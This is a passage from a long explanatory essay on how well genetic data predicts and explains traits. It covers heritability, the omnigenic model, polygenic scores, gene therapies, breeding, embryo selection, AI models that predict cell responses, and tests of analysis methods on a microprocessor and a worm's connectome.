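| Year | People | Variants or regions found | Variation in height explained | Source |
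|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Over 50,000 (three studies) | 54 | About 5% | *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* |
| 2010 | Over 180,000 | 180 | About 10% | *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* |
| 2014 | About 250,000 | 697 | 16% | Boyle and colleagues |
| 2018 | About 700,000 | 3,290 | 24% | *Genes and genomes and unnecessary complexity in precision medicine* |
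| 2022 | 5.4 million | 12,111 | 40% (European ancestry) | Yengo and colleagues |

Most of the gap had closed in principle long before 2022. In 2010 Yang and colleagues measured how similar pairs of unrelated people were across all common variants at once, without trying to identify individual variants. If pairs who share slightly more of their DNA are also slightly closer in height, the strength of that pattern gives the combined effect of all the variants, including those too weak to find one by one. Together, the variants explained about 45% of the variation in height. According to a 2019 meeting summary from the National Human Genome Research Institute, most of the heritability was undetected rather than missing.

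Wainschtein and colleagues extended this method to rare variants by using the complete genomes of 347,630 people in UK Biobank, a British health database. Across 34 traits and diseases, the genomes accounted for an average of 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives in the same database. Common variants accounted for 68 percentage points of this, and rare variants for 20. The two estimates did not differ significantly for 15 traits. A few traits remain puzzling. For example, the genomes accounted for only a third of the heritability of the length of telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes. Everyone in the main analysis had European ancestry.

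According to *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, both sides of the long argument over heritability think this result settles it, but they disagree about what it shows. The 88% is a share of the heritability, not of the total variation in a trait. On average, the genomes accounted for 28% of that variation, from 7.5% for number of children to 71% for height. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* reports that three methods give averages near 30%, and argues that estimates from relatives also include the effects of shared surroundings.

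Wainschtein and colleagues could trace only about a quarter of the variation that the genomes captured to specific variants. These variants explained 31% of the part due to common variants and 11% of the part due to rare ones. Several of them affected many traits. One common variant in the gene *SLC39A8* was associated with 14 of the 34 traits. Only about 8% of the variants had detectable links to two or more traits, but this figure is a minimum because weak effects go undetected.

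### The omnigenic model

In 2017, Boyle and colleagues estimated that more than 100,000 variants independently affect height, and that most stretches of 100,000 letters in the genome contain at least one. Researchers had expected the hits to cluster in genes with an obvious role in each trait. The median SNP in the genome is associated with a height difference of 0.14 millimeters, a tenth of the difference for SNPs that pass the GWAS threshold. Boyle and colleagues found that the variants contributing to diseases were similarly spread out. In schizophrenia, genes active mainly in the brain contributed more per variant than genes active everywhere, but genes active everywhere contributed more in total because there are so many more of them. Genes that are inactive in the brain contributed little or nothing.

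The omnigenic model is a proposed explanation for why thousands of genes can influence a single trait. A modest number of core genes affect the trait directly. Almost all other active genes, called peripheral genes, have some influence on the core genes because cells regulate their genes through dense networks. Each peripheral gene has a very small effect on the trait, but the effects of thousands of them add up.

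Liu and colleagues later made this precise. They define a gene as core if its product affects the trait without acting through the regulation of another gene. The trait is then a sum over the core genes:

trait = average + Σ γⱼ (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) + noise

Here xⱼ is the activity of core gene j in one person, x̄ⱼ is its average in the population, and γⱼ is the effect on the trait of one extra unit of activity. Variants near gene j can change xⱼ, and so can distant variants that alter other genes that regulate gene j. Liu and colleagues estimate from studies of humans, mice, flies and yeast that distant variants account for about 70% of the inherited variation in gene activity.

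That alone would leave 30% of the heritability near the core genes, but correlations between core genes can lower that share. Suppose a trait has 100 core genes with equal effects, and the inherited variation in each one's activity has a variance of 1, of which nearby variants supply 0.3. If the genes vary independently, their variances add up to 100, and nearby variants supply 30. If distant variants instead give every pair of core genes a weak correlation of 0.1, the 4,950 pairs add 2 × 4,950 × 0.1 = 990 to the total. Nearby variants still supply 30, which is now less than 3% of 1,090. A short list of genes could therefore control a trait even though the variants near them explain almost none of its heritability.

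The main dispute is whether such a list exists. In a 2018 reply described in Quanta Magazine's *Theory Suggests That All Genes Affect Every Complex Trait*, Naomi Wray, Peter Visscher and colleagues called core genes an unwarranted assumption and urged researchers to let the data on each trait guide them. Wray thinks the effects in most common diseases may come from disturbances at innumerable positions in the genome, together with the environment. Boyle and colleagues had already acknowledged that some diseases might lack core genes and that the boundary between core and peripheral genes might be gradual.

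Some later evidence supports the omnigenic model. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* reports that even the level of a single molecule in the body, urate, can depend on an enormous number of variants. The huge number of variants behind a disease such as diabetes therefore cannot be fully explained by the disease combining several processes, each with its own genes. Evidence from yeast fits the model less well. In *Dynamic genetic architecture of yeast response to environmental perturbation*, the best-connected positions in the network had little or no effect of their own and instead changed the effects of others, whereas in the omnigenic model many genes modify a well-connected few.

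Other researchers have tried to trace how mutations act through the gene network. *Understanding How Mutations Affect Diseases* (Institute of Science and Technology Austria, 2024) describes a "quantitative omnigenic model" by Ružičková, Hledík and Tkačik. They combined yeast DNA with the known map of which yeast genes regulate which to predict how active each gene would be. Their aim was to show the chain of steps from a mutation to its effect, not to predict better than ordinary GWAS. Yeast is a favorable case because biologists already know much of its network, and gene activity is a much simpler outcome than a disease.

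*Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits* (Ota et al., 2025) combines two kinds of human data. The first comes from "burden tests", which compare people who carry a broken copy of a gene with everyone else to show whether losing the gene raises or lowers a trait. The second comes from a leukemia cell line that biologists often use to study red blood cells. An MIT researcher had earlier disabled every gene in this line, one at a time, and recorded how the activity of the others changed, according to Gladstone Institutes' *Genomic Maps Untangle the Complex Roots of Disease*. Ota and colleagues used these records to link regulator genes to "programs", groups of genes that work together, and the programs to blood traits. The resulting map provides much more than a list of genes associated with each trait, but it depended on someone having already intervened on the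 genes in a suitable type of cell.

Ota's work and the yeast model show that the routes of some of the diffuse effects can be traced, but neither proves that every trait has a small core. *The Enigma of Finnish and Sardinian Type 1 Diabetes Incidence* calls the omnigenic model "now well-supported", while Sinnott-Armstrong, Fields and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding genetic variants in context* that not all geneticists accept it.

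### What polygenic scores predict

Forecasting a trait does not require settling this dispute. A polygenic score multiplies the number of copies a person has of each variant by the variant's estimated effect and adds up the results. Companies already use such scores to rank embryos.

The height score built by Yengo and colleagues explains 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry who were not in the original data. Of two random people, the one with the higher score would be taller about 72% of the time. About 95% of people are within 9 centimeters of the height predicted from their score, compared with within 12 centimeters of the average height. The average height of a person's parents predicts height about as well as the score, and combining the two works better than using either alone.

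Scores for disease are less precise but can still be useful. For coronary heart disease, they can identify the roughly 8% of people of European ancestry whose risk is at least three times that of the rest. Most people in that group will not have a heart attack soon, but doctors can reasonably start treating some of them earlier.

The same height score explains only 10–20% of the variation in people of other ancestries. The underlying biology seems to differ much less than this drop in accuracy suggests. When Yengo and colleagues compared the variants' effects across five ancestry groups, the correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.99. They attribute the lost accuracy mostly to differences in how common the variants are and in which nearby variants are inherited with them. A SNP that reliably marks a causal variant in Europeans may be a poor marker in other groups. About three-quarters of the participants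 had mainly European ancestry, so the score's weights fit that group best.

Scores can also mispredict traits when living conditions change. South Korean women born in the 1990s grew up to be about 20 centimeters taller than those born a century earlier, though their genes could not have changed much in that time. A score fitted to the earlier generation might still have ranked the later women fairly well, but it would have badly underestimated their heights. Even among people of the same ancestry in Britain, the accuracy of scores for blood pressure, body weight and schooling varies with sex, age or social class.

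Comparing siblings helps show how much of a score reflects a person's own DNA. Each child receives a random half of each parent's DNA, so differences between siblings' scores do not come from the family's income or neighborhood. In such comparisons, the estimated effects of variants shrink by only about a tenth for height but by nearly half for schooling. Parents provide their children's home environment as well as their genes, and people tend to marry partners with similar schooling. Both exaggerate the variants' apparent effects. When Wainschtein and colleagues corrected for the choice of partners, their estimate of the heritability of schooling from one method fell from 46% to 35%. A score for schooling can therefore predict fairly well across a population even though much of its success comes from things that editing a child's DNA would not change.

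### Why the sequence does not determine gene activity

A nerve cell and a skin cell in the same person have almost exactly the same DNA but use different genes, so the state of the cell matters as well as the sequence. This makes GWAS hits much harder to interpret, since Wainschtein and colleagues found that 83% of the heritability in the genomes they studied came from variants outside the parts that encode proteins. Variants inside those parts contribute more individually, on average, as they make up 0.7% of all variants but account for 17% of the heritability.

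Many of the other variants probably act through enhancers, stretches of DNA that can switch on a gene millions of letters away, with other genes in between. A protein called cohesin pulls the DNA into loops that bring enhancer and gene together. The components then interact loosely and briefly, so two neighboring skin cells may be using their genes slightly differently at the same moment. Regulatory proteins also have trouble reaching tightly packed DNA, and the genes there are usually silent. Chemical marks on the DNA and its packaging affect how tightly it is packed, and cells copy these marks when they divide, so a gene's activity depends partly on the cell's history. The genome biologist Wendy Bickmore told Quanta Magazine that it's "embarrassing" that nobody knows where all the enhancers are 25 years after the Human Genome Project.

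Even a variant inside a gene can have different effects in different tissues. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues give the example of *LMNA*, where different variants can cause heart disease, muscular dystrophy or premature aging. They also report that doctors have interpreted only about 2% of known variants that change a protein's amino acids, and classified four out of five of those as being of "uncertain significance".

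Researchers now train AI models to learn these rules from data. AlphaGenome, from Google DeepMind, takes in up to a million DNA letters and predicts the results of laboratory measurements in many types of cell: which genes are active, how accessible the DNA is, and how the cell cuts and joins its messenger molecules. To assess a variant, a researcher runs the model on the sequence with and without it and compares the outputs. DeepMind reported that AlphaGenome matched or beat earlier models on nearly all of its tests of variant effects. The model works best when the effect is local, as when a variant damages a site where the cell cuts a messenger molecule.

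DeepMind also acknowledges that AlphaGenome has trouble with enhancers more than 100,000 letters from their gene and with patterns specific to one tissue, and that it was not built to predict a whole person's traits. Earlier models of the same type did poorly at predicting differences in gene activity between people, and often got the direction wrong. Another model, Evo 2, learns from the DNA of many species which sequences are plausible. This helps flag badly damaging variants, which evolution tends to remove, but helps much less with the weak common variants that account for most of the heritability.

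Bickmore expects AlphaGenome to be useful "but with limitations", because data are missing for most of the body's cell types and for how they change during development. More measurements could fill those gaps. The biologist Adrian Woolfson objects that diet, surroundings and the microbes in the body also shape traits, and more DNA data cannot capture these influences because the genome contains no record of them.

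### From prediction to control

Statistical maps are good for estimating how well DNA could predict a trait in a given population. Heritability limits this accuracy. A score that adds up the variants Wainschtein and colleagues studied could explain at most about 71% of the variation in height in a population like theirs, or 7.5% of the variation in number of children. Researchers can compare any score with this limit by testing it on people whose data they did not use to build it. Few claims about the internals of neural networks come with a comparable limit.

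Statistical maps from genomes to traits can predict a trait without showing how to control it. A polygenic score may predict well from markers that don't affect the trait themselves, so changing those markers would have no effect. The estimated effects are also averages over the other variants and environments of the people in the sample, so they may not hold after many genetic changes at once.

A gene can also look unimportant in a GWAS and still be an excellent drug target. Liu and colleagues point out that natural selection acts most strongly against variants with large effects, so the genes that matter most may show only small differences between people. A drug can have a much larger effect than those differences do. For example, cholesterol levels are highly polygenic, and common variants in the gene for the enzyme that statins block change LDL cholesterol by a few percent at most, while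 statins often lower it by 30–50%. A geneticist interviewed in *Challenges in understanding common disease* uses statins to argue that a trait can depend on a great many genes, each with effects on other traits, and still have an effective treatment. A Japanese biochemist found the first statin in a mold in the 1970s, decades before anyone ran a GWAS on cholesterol.

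## Changing genes, cells and breeding populations

Natural differences between people are a poor guide to what a deliberate change can achieve, as statins show, so biologists make the change to find out.

### Two targets that worked

People with sickle cell disease have a mutation in a gene for adult hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. The altered protein clumps together and bends the cells into stiff crescents, which block small blood vessels and cause attacks of severe pain. Fetuses use a different form of hemoglobin that the mutation does not affect. Most people make very little of it after their first year, but some make more. Doctors have known for decades that patients with more fetal hemoglobin tend to be less ill.

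In 2007 and 2008, GWAS of fetal hemoglobin levels found a strong association with variants in *BCL11A*, a gene nobody had connected with hemoglobin. Vijay Sankaran, Stuart Orkin and colleagues reduced the gene's activity in developing red blood cells, and the cells made more fetal hemoglobin. Disabling the gene throughout the body would do serious harm, because the brain and some immune cells need it. But the associated variants lay in an enhancer. Orkin's group found that this enhancer was essential for the gene's activity in developing red blood cells but not in those immune cells. In 2015 the group used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to cut the enhancer at hundreds of positions, a different one in each cell, and found that much of its effect depended on one short stretch.

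The therapy exa-cel, sold as Casgevy, cuts the enhancer in that stretch. Doctors collect a patient's blood stem cells, edit them in a laboratory, destroy the remaining stem cells in the bone marrow with chemotherapy and return the edited ones. Frangoul and colleagues reported in 2024 that 29 of the 30 patients followed for long enough went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. Fetal hemoglobin rose to about 40% of the patients' total. Researchers had predicted this rise before anyone tried the edit in a patient, and the enhancer largely confines the edit's effect to one type of cell. The chemotherapy is much less selective and can leave patients infertile.

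Genetics also led to a new class of cholesterol drugs. The protein PCSK9 makes liver cells destroy the receptors they use to remove LDL cholesterol from the blood. In 2003 French researchers found that overactive versions of the protein cause very high cholesterol in some families. Jonathan Cohen, Helen Hobbs and colleagues then looked for people with broken copies of the gene. Among Black participants in a 15-year American study, the 2.6% who carried a broken copy had 28% less LDL cholesterol than the others and 88% less coronary heart disease. Researchers also found a healthy woman with no working copy.

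Two antibodies that block PCSK9 reached the market in 2015. In a trial with 27,564 patients, one of them cut LDL cholesterol by 59% but reduced heart attacks, strokes and related events by only 15% over about two years. The carriers had low cholesterol from birth, while the patients began treatment after decades of damage to their arteries. So the genetic evidence correctly predicted that the drug would help, but not how much.

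Both targets were unusually favorable. In each case, turning down one gene had a large effect, and people with natural variants had already shown that reducing its activity was beneficial. The treatments were also easy to deliver, because doctors can remove blood stem cells and return them, and PCSK9 circulates in the blood. The review *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* calls the success of PCSK9 "an outlier".

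### How often genetic evidence leads to a drug

In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024), Minikel, Painter and colleagues examined 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease that companies had worked on since 2000. They counted a pairing as genetically supported if studies had linked the target's gene to that disease or a very similar one. Supported pairings were 2.6 times as likely as the rest to get from first human trials to market. The ratio was 3.7 when the evidence came from diseases caused by a single gene, where there is less doubt about which gene is responsible. The size of a variant's natural effect made no significant difference, which fits the experience with statins.

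Only about 10% of drug programs that reach human trials end in approval, so even with a 2.6-fold advantage, roughly three-quarters of those with genetic support would fail. The odds are far worse for a gene picked straight from a GWAS. Minikel and colleagues examined type 2 diabetes, where new scans had raised the number of associated genes from 217 to 862. Four of the 19 genes with evidence from single-gene disorders were targets of drugs on the market, compared with three of the hundreds of genes that had only GWAS evidence.

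Those figures partly reflect how little companies have tried. Minikel and colleagues estimated that only 1.1% of genetically supported gene-disease pairs had reached human trials. Drug programs that started from genetic evidence took an average of 13 years to go from the genetic association to a first trial.

In most cases, though, geneticists discovered the supporting evidence after the drug program had begun, so the 2.6 describes past programs better than it forecasts new ones. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) found that for single-gene disorders the advantage also held for later outcomes. The 2.6 estimate is hard to reproduce because it relies on a commercial database, according to *ct-validation*, an open tool for such comparisons. However, *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* used evidence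 from the public Open Targets Platform and found a pattern in the same direction, with 27% lower odds of genetic support for trials that stopped early.

### When organisms make up for a lost gene

A drug or edit can also fail because other genes take over. By 2002 an international consortium had deleted nearly all of the roughly 6,000 genes in baker's yeast, one per strain, and fewer than a fifth of the deletions killed the cells. The other strains survived partly because laboratory conditions were favorable. Hillenmeyer and colleagues (2008) grew the strains in more than 1,000 different chemical and nutritional environments and found that 97% of the genes affected growth in at least one of them.

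How biologists disable a gene can also change the result. In zebrafish, using a chemical to block the messenger molecules from a gene called *egfl7* causes severe defects in the blood vessels, but fish with a mutation that breaks the gene itself look mostly normal. Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015) gave the chemical to the mutant fish, which had little reaction to it, so toxicity, which many biologists had suspected, could not be the main cause of the defects. Unlike the fish with blocked messengers, the mutants had increased the activity of other genes, including some whose proteins share a part with the missing one. Later studies suggest that in some mutants the cell destroys the faulty messengers, which activates genes with similar sequences.

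*Half dozen of one, six billion of the other* (2015), a perspective article on cell regulation, describes a similar problem in a roundworm. Early experiments suggested that the gene *elt-2* was the master switch for building a gut, but worms without it still form a rough gut. Removing a second gene, *elt-7*, as well does much more damage, but some normal gut cells remain among the defective ones.

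The same article describes attempts to turn one type of cell into another, which require coordinated changes in many genes. Researchers can turn fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell, into nerve cells by switching on three regulatory genes, but the new cells keep traces of their old pattern of gene activity. Researchers have also converted immune cells into another type. A program called CellNet compared the converted cells with natural cells of the intended type and proposed further changes, which improved the conversion.

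### Additive traits in cells full of interactions

Adding up the effects of individual genes can predict traits even though genes often back each other up. Bloom and colleagues (2013) tested this approach by crossing a laboratory strain of yeast with a wine strain and measuring how well about 1,000 of the offspring grew under 46 conditions. For a typical trait, they found about a dozen relevant places in the genome, which together explained nearly all of the additive part of the heritable variation. Interactions between genes contributed from almost none to about half of the heritable variation, depending on the trait. A yeast cross is much easier to analyze than a human population because each parent's version of a gene occurs in about half of the offspring and every strain grows in the same controlled conditions.

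Costanzo and colleagues (2016) looked for interactions between genes directly. They built more than 23 million yeast strains, each with two disabled or weakened genes, and compared their growth with the growth expected from the two single mutations. About 550,000 gene pairs produced worse growth than expected, and about 350,000 produced better growth.

These results are compatible. Costanzo's interactions involve only about 4% of the gene pairs, and deleting a gene is usually a more drastic change than the natural differences between two strains. Interactions can also look additive in a population. For example, two genes might do the same job, so that growth falls by one unit only when both are broken. If each gene is broken in half of the offspring, independently of the other, then breaking either one lowers growth by half a unit on average, because half of the offspring with that gene broken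 lack the other too. Adding these two average effects explains two-thirds of the variation in growth, although breaking either gene alone has no effect.

A score based on those averages would predict growth fairly well in that population, but it would be a bad guide for editing a particular cell. It would predict that breaking the first gene reduces growth by half a unit, when the actual reduction is zero if the second gene works and one unit if it does not.

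### Breeding without knowing the genes

Breeders need to predict which animals will have the best offspring, but they don't need to know what each gene does. Dairy breeders used to judge a bull by his daughters' milk, so they had to wait for the daughters to be born and grow up. Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard (2001) proposed judging young animals from their DNA instead. Their method estimates the effects of all the variants together and adds them up, rather than keeping only the variants that pass a strict statistical test. In a simulated population, predictions based only on significant variants had a correlation of 0.32 with the animals' true genetic value, while methods that used all the variants reached 0.73 to 0.85.

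Genetic gain per year roughly equals prediction accuracy times how selective the breeders are times the genetic spread in the herd, divided by the length of a generation. A less accurate prediction can therefore bring faster progress if it shortens the generation. If accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.7 but a generation shrinks from seven years to two and a half, yearly gain more than doubles.

American Holstein breeders adopted the method around 2009. García-Ruiz and colleagues (2016) found that the average age of bulls at the birth of their breeding sons then fell from about seven years to less than two and a half. Yearly genetic gains rose by 50–100% for milk, fat and protein yields, and three- to fourfold for traits with low heritability, such as fertility.

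Selection can also move a trait far beyond its original range. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised a line of chickens unchanged since 1957 alongside a commercial breed from 2005, on the same feed. At eight weeks, the older type weighed 0.9 kilograms and the modern one 4.2 kilograms. Breeders achieved this without having to list the responsible genes. However, they had many generations to do it and could choose new parents each time based on how the last generation turned out, whereas someone who edits an embryo has to make all the changes at once.

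Selective breeding has had serious side effects. Fast-growing chickens are prone to leg and heart problems. Holstein fertility fell for decades while breeders selected mainly for milk, and began to recover after they also selected for fertility. In Nordic Red cattle, Kadri and colleagues (2014) found a DNA deletion that raises milk yield in cows with one copy but kills embryos that inherit two. The deletion had become common because breeders selected for the higher milk yield without being able to see the embryo losses.

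A Holstein bull named Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, born in 1962, spread another such mutation. His daughters produced so much milk that his DNA eventually made up about 14% of the breed's genome in the United States. In 2011 researchers noticed that no living Holstein had two copies of one stretch of DNA that he had carried. It contained a broken gene that had caused an estimated 500,000 miscarriages. For decades breeders had increased milk production without knowing that they were also causing these miscarriages. They can now test for the gene and avoid mating two carriers.

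### Choosing and editing human embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilization could apply the same scores to their embryos, but they have only a few to choose from. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) calculated how much the best-scoring embryo would differ from the average one. Embryos from the same parents have about half as much genetic variance as the whole population, so the expected gain is roughly:

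gain = k × (standard deviation of the trait) × √(r²/2)

Here r² is the share of the trait's variation that the score explains, and k depends on the number of embryos, rising from 1.16 for five to only 1.54 for ten. For height, with five embryos, a standard deviation of 6 centimeters and a score that explains a quarter of the variation, the gain is about 2.5 centimeters. For IQ, the researchers estimated a gain of about 2.5 points. The height score that Yengo and colleagues later built would raise the height gain to about 3 centimeters, or slightly less after accounting for the score's lower accuracy within families.

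Individual results vary widely around these averages. Karavani and colleagues also looked at 28 large families with adult children. The child with the highest height score was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the sibling average in five.

The case for selection is stronger for diseases. Lencz and colleagues (2021), a team that overlapped with Karavani's, calculated that choosing the embryo with the lowest risk score out of five could cut the risk of schizophrenia by roughly half. The disease affects about 1% of people, so about 200 couples would have to choose this way to prevent one case. Critics add that parents may unknowingly select for other traits too. For example, variants associated with more schooling are also associated with a slightly higher risk of bipolar disorder.

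Editing could have much larger effects because it is not limited to the variants the parents carry. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) modeled the effect of safely editing ten well-chosen variants for a disease. In their model, the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes fell from 10% to about 0.2%, and that of coronary artery disease from 6% to about 0.1%. Visscher doubts that most traits have core genes, and the model doesn't rely on them. It assumes that each variant adds to or subtracts from an underlying liability to the disease, and that people become ill when their total passes a threshold.

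On this assumption, lowering the risk of diabetes from 10% to 0.2% requires a shift of about 1.6 standard deviations in liability, or 0.16 per edited variant, which is a large effect for a single variant. The model uses variants with unusually large effects, some of them rare, so it requires far fewer edits than the earlier calculation with thousands of equal variants would suggest.

In a commentary published with the model, Carmi, Greely and Mitchell objected that nobody knows for certain which variants cause these diseases and which only mark them. *Open Problems in Human Trait Genetics* (Brandes, Weissbrod and Linial, 2021) explains that this is hard to settle because experiments have confirmed so few causal variants that geneticists mostly have to test their methods on simulated data. But even if three of the ten edits changed only markers and had no effect, the shift would shrink to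 about 1.1 standard deviations, and the risk of diabetes would still fall from 10% to about 0.8%.

Visscher and colleagues also discuss a more serious problem, which is effects on other traits. One version of the gene *TYK2* protects against several autoimmune diseases, but people with two copies of it are more vulnerable to tuberculosis. The dairy industry discovered similar trade-offs only after breeding millions of animals. An edit to a human embryo could take a lifetime to evaluate, and the person's children could inherit it.

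The tools for editing human embryos are not ready either. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. He had tried to copy a natural deletion in the gene *CCR5* but produced different mutations, and the evidence suggested that not all of the twins' cells had the same ones. Scientists can make many edits in animals. The company eGenesis has bred pigs with 69 edits so that surgeons can transplant their kidneys into people. Its scientists edit cells in a dish, check them and clone pigs from the ones with the correct edits, but it would not be acceptable to make a child this way.

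### Predicting how a cell will respond

Cells in a dish are a much easier test of prediction than people. In an experiment called Perturb-seq, biologists raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene in each cell and then measure the activity of thousands of others. Several groups have trained large neural networks on data from millions of cells, hoping to predict the results without doing the experiment.

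*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven of these networks with very simple methods. The first test used data from leukemia cells in which biologists had activated 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes. One simple method predicted the result for each pair by adding the changes from the two single-gene experiments. All the networks made larger errors, even though they had trained on half of the pairs and the simple method had used none.

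Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. In an interaction, the effects of changing the two genes don't simply add. No network was better at finding interactions than a method that always predicts no change, even though the networks should have had an advantage there. The networks rarely predicted that two genes together would have more than the sum of their separate effects, and they were usually wrong when they did.

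In another test, the networks predicted the effects of perturbing genes that had not been perturbed in their training data. None was consistently more accurate than a method that predicted the average of all the training results for every gene. The most accurate method was a simple linear model that used data from perturbation experiments in a different type of cell. The comparison covered only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, and the researchers did not claim that deep learning could never work.

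Larger comparisons have mostly supported them. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets. Predicted and measured gene activity often had a correlation above 0.95, but most genes barely change, so a model can score well by copying an untreated cell. Simple additive and linear methods often performed best on pairs of genes if the training data included at least one of the two. One network, PerturbNet, was clearly better than the others at identifying which genes would change, although on average it got only 56% of the top 100 right. No method worked reliably on new cell types.

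The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, runs a yearly competition on this problem. Its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reported that models were "not yet consistently outperforming naive baselines across all metrics". In 2026 the organizers made the task harder. For the final test, teams had to predict the effects of turning down 300 genes in three cell lines for which they had seen only untreated cells.

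According to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, the leading teams all started from measured responses in other cells and adjusted them. At least 277 of the 300 genes already appeared in public experiments. The sequencing company Illumina won using its own huge collection of such measurements, and two independent researchers came second by carefully combining public data. But the top models' predictions for the same gene were too similar across cell lines, with a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.55 in the real experiments. The models also predicted too many changes. Turning down a gene typically changed a few dozen others significantly, while the winning model predicted about 500 in the validation round.

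The best evidence that networks are improving comes from *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh et al., 2026). It describes a Google DeepMind model trained on 564 million cells and tested in 32 settings that involved unfamiliar genes, drugs, cells or patients. Because repeated experiments never agree perfectly, the paper reports how much of the achievable signal each method captured. CellGemma captured 49%, compared with 33% for a method that predicts the average response and 31% for the best earlier model that could handle as wide a range of tasks. This contradicts the finding that networks cannot beat the average, but the average is not always the strongest simple method, and CellGemma still misses about half of the achievable signal.

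Control requires working backward from a desired response to the change that will produce it. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) reports that three models built to predict responses did little better than chance at identifying which gene had caused a response in an unfamiliar cell line. Wang and colleagues used a model, CellGemma, to search for changes that would make thyroid cancer cells display more GPNMB, a protein that engineered immune cells can recognize and attack. CellGemma simulated turning down every gene and adding each of 15,000 compounds, and the researchers tested promising candidates in the laboratory. Some compounds increased GPNMB and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, but the size of the effect varied between cell lines.

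## Tests on systems whose every part is known

When a prediction about a living cell fails, it is hard to tell whether the problem is the method or the data, because so much about cells remains unmeasured. One way to judge a method is to try it on something people already understand. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Yuri Lazebnik (2002) imagined biologists trying to repair a broken radio by cataloguing its parts and removing them one at a time. He thought this might work if a single part had burned out, but probably not if several parts were badly tuned, because their appearance and connections would not reveal the fault.

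### A microprocessor and three video games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had already photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electronic switches, connect. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run the console's games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviors, and the transistors as its nerve cells.

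"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" disabled each transistor in a simulated chip in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. Disabling any one of about 45% of the transistors made no difference to any game, and disabling any one of another 44% stopped all three. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games when disabled, and 186 stopped only one.

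A biologist who got the same result by knocking out genes might conclude that some of those 186 are "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because each transistor helps to perform a basic operation, such as adding two numbers, that any program might use. Presumably, breaking a transistor stops only one game when that game needs the operation before its first frame and the other two do not. A researcher can predict from the experiment that breaking the same transistor again will stop the same game, but can predict little about a fourth game, which may need a different mix of operations.

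Other methods gave similarly mixed results. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as some nerve cells in the eye and brain respond to light. Yet those transistors have no direct role in setting brightness. Another method tests for influence by checking whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly detected the influence of the registers, which store numbers, on the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. For Pitfall, though, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

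The most successful method summarized the activity of all the transistors as six patterns. Some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. But Jonas and Kording could recognize those patterns only by comparing them with 25 signals whose purposes they already knew.

One objection is that a chip running three programs is a poor stand-in for a brain or a trained network, and Jonas and Kording partly agree. They started the games but didn't play them, so much of what the chip can do went unused. They also write that they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they had made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation. Some of the failure therefore came from the choice of experiments. The chip also tolerates little damage, whereas brains often have spare capacity and can adapt to an injury.

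These differences do not necessarily make an evolved system easier to understand. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used random variation and selection to configure a programmable chip to tell two tones apart. *Half dozen of one, six billion of the other* recounts that after about 4,100 generations the circuit worked very well with only 100 cells, the chip's small programmable units. Thompson then froze every cell he could without affecting performance. Five of the remaining cells had no wired path to the rest of the circuit, yet one of them had a large effect on its performance. The same configuration worked less well on another part of the chip. The circuit apparently relied on physical effects in the silicon that circuit diagrams leave out. A neural network cannot rely on such effects to the same degree, because its weights and code specify the whole computation.

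### The wiring of a worm and a fly

Neuroscientists have complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, for a few small animals. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 nerve cells, and biologists published a nearly complete diagram of their connections in 1986. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) compared such diagrams to genome sequences and suggested that knowing the wiring was probably necessary, but perhaps not sufficient, for understanding a nervous system.

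In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how well a worm's wiring predicts the way its nerve cells respond to one another. They used light to activate one nerve cell at a time in the heads of 113 worms and recorded how the others responded. This gave them data on 23,433 pairs of cells, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By their strict standard, 6% of the pairs showed a reliable response.

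The researchers then simulated the same experiment using the known connections, including indirect routes through other cells. Pairs with strong predicted responses tended to have stronger measured responses. But the predicted sizes were so far off that using the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Agreement remained poor even when the researchers chose the strength of each connection, and whether it excites or inhibits, to best fit the measurements.

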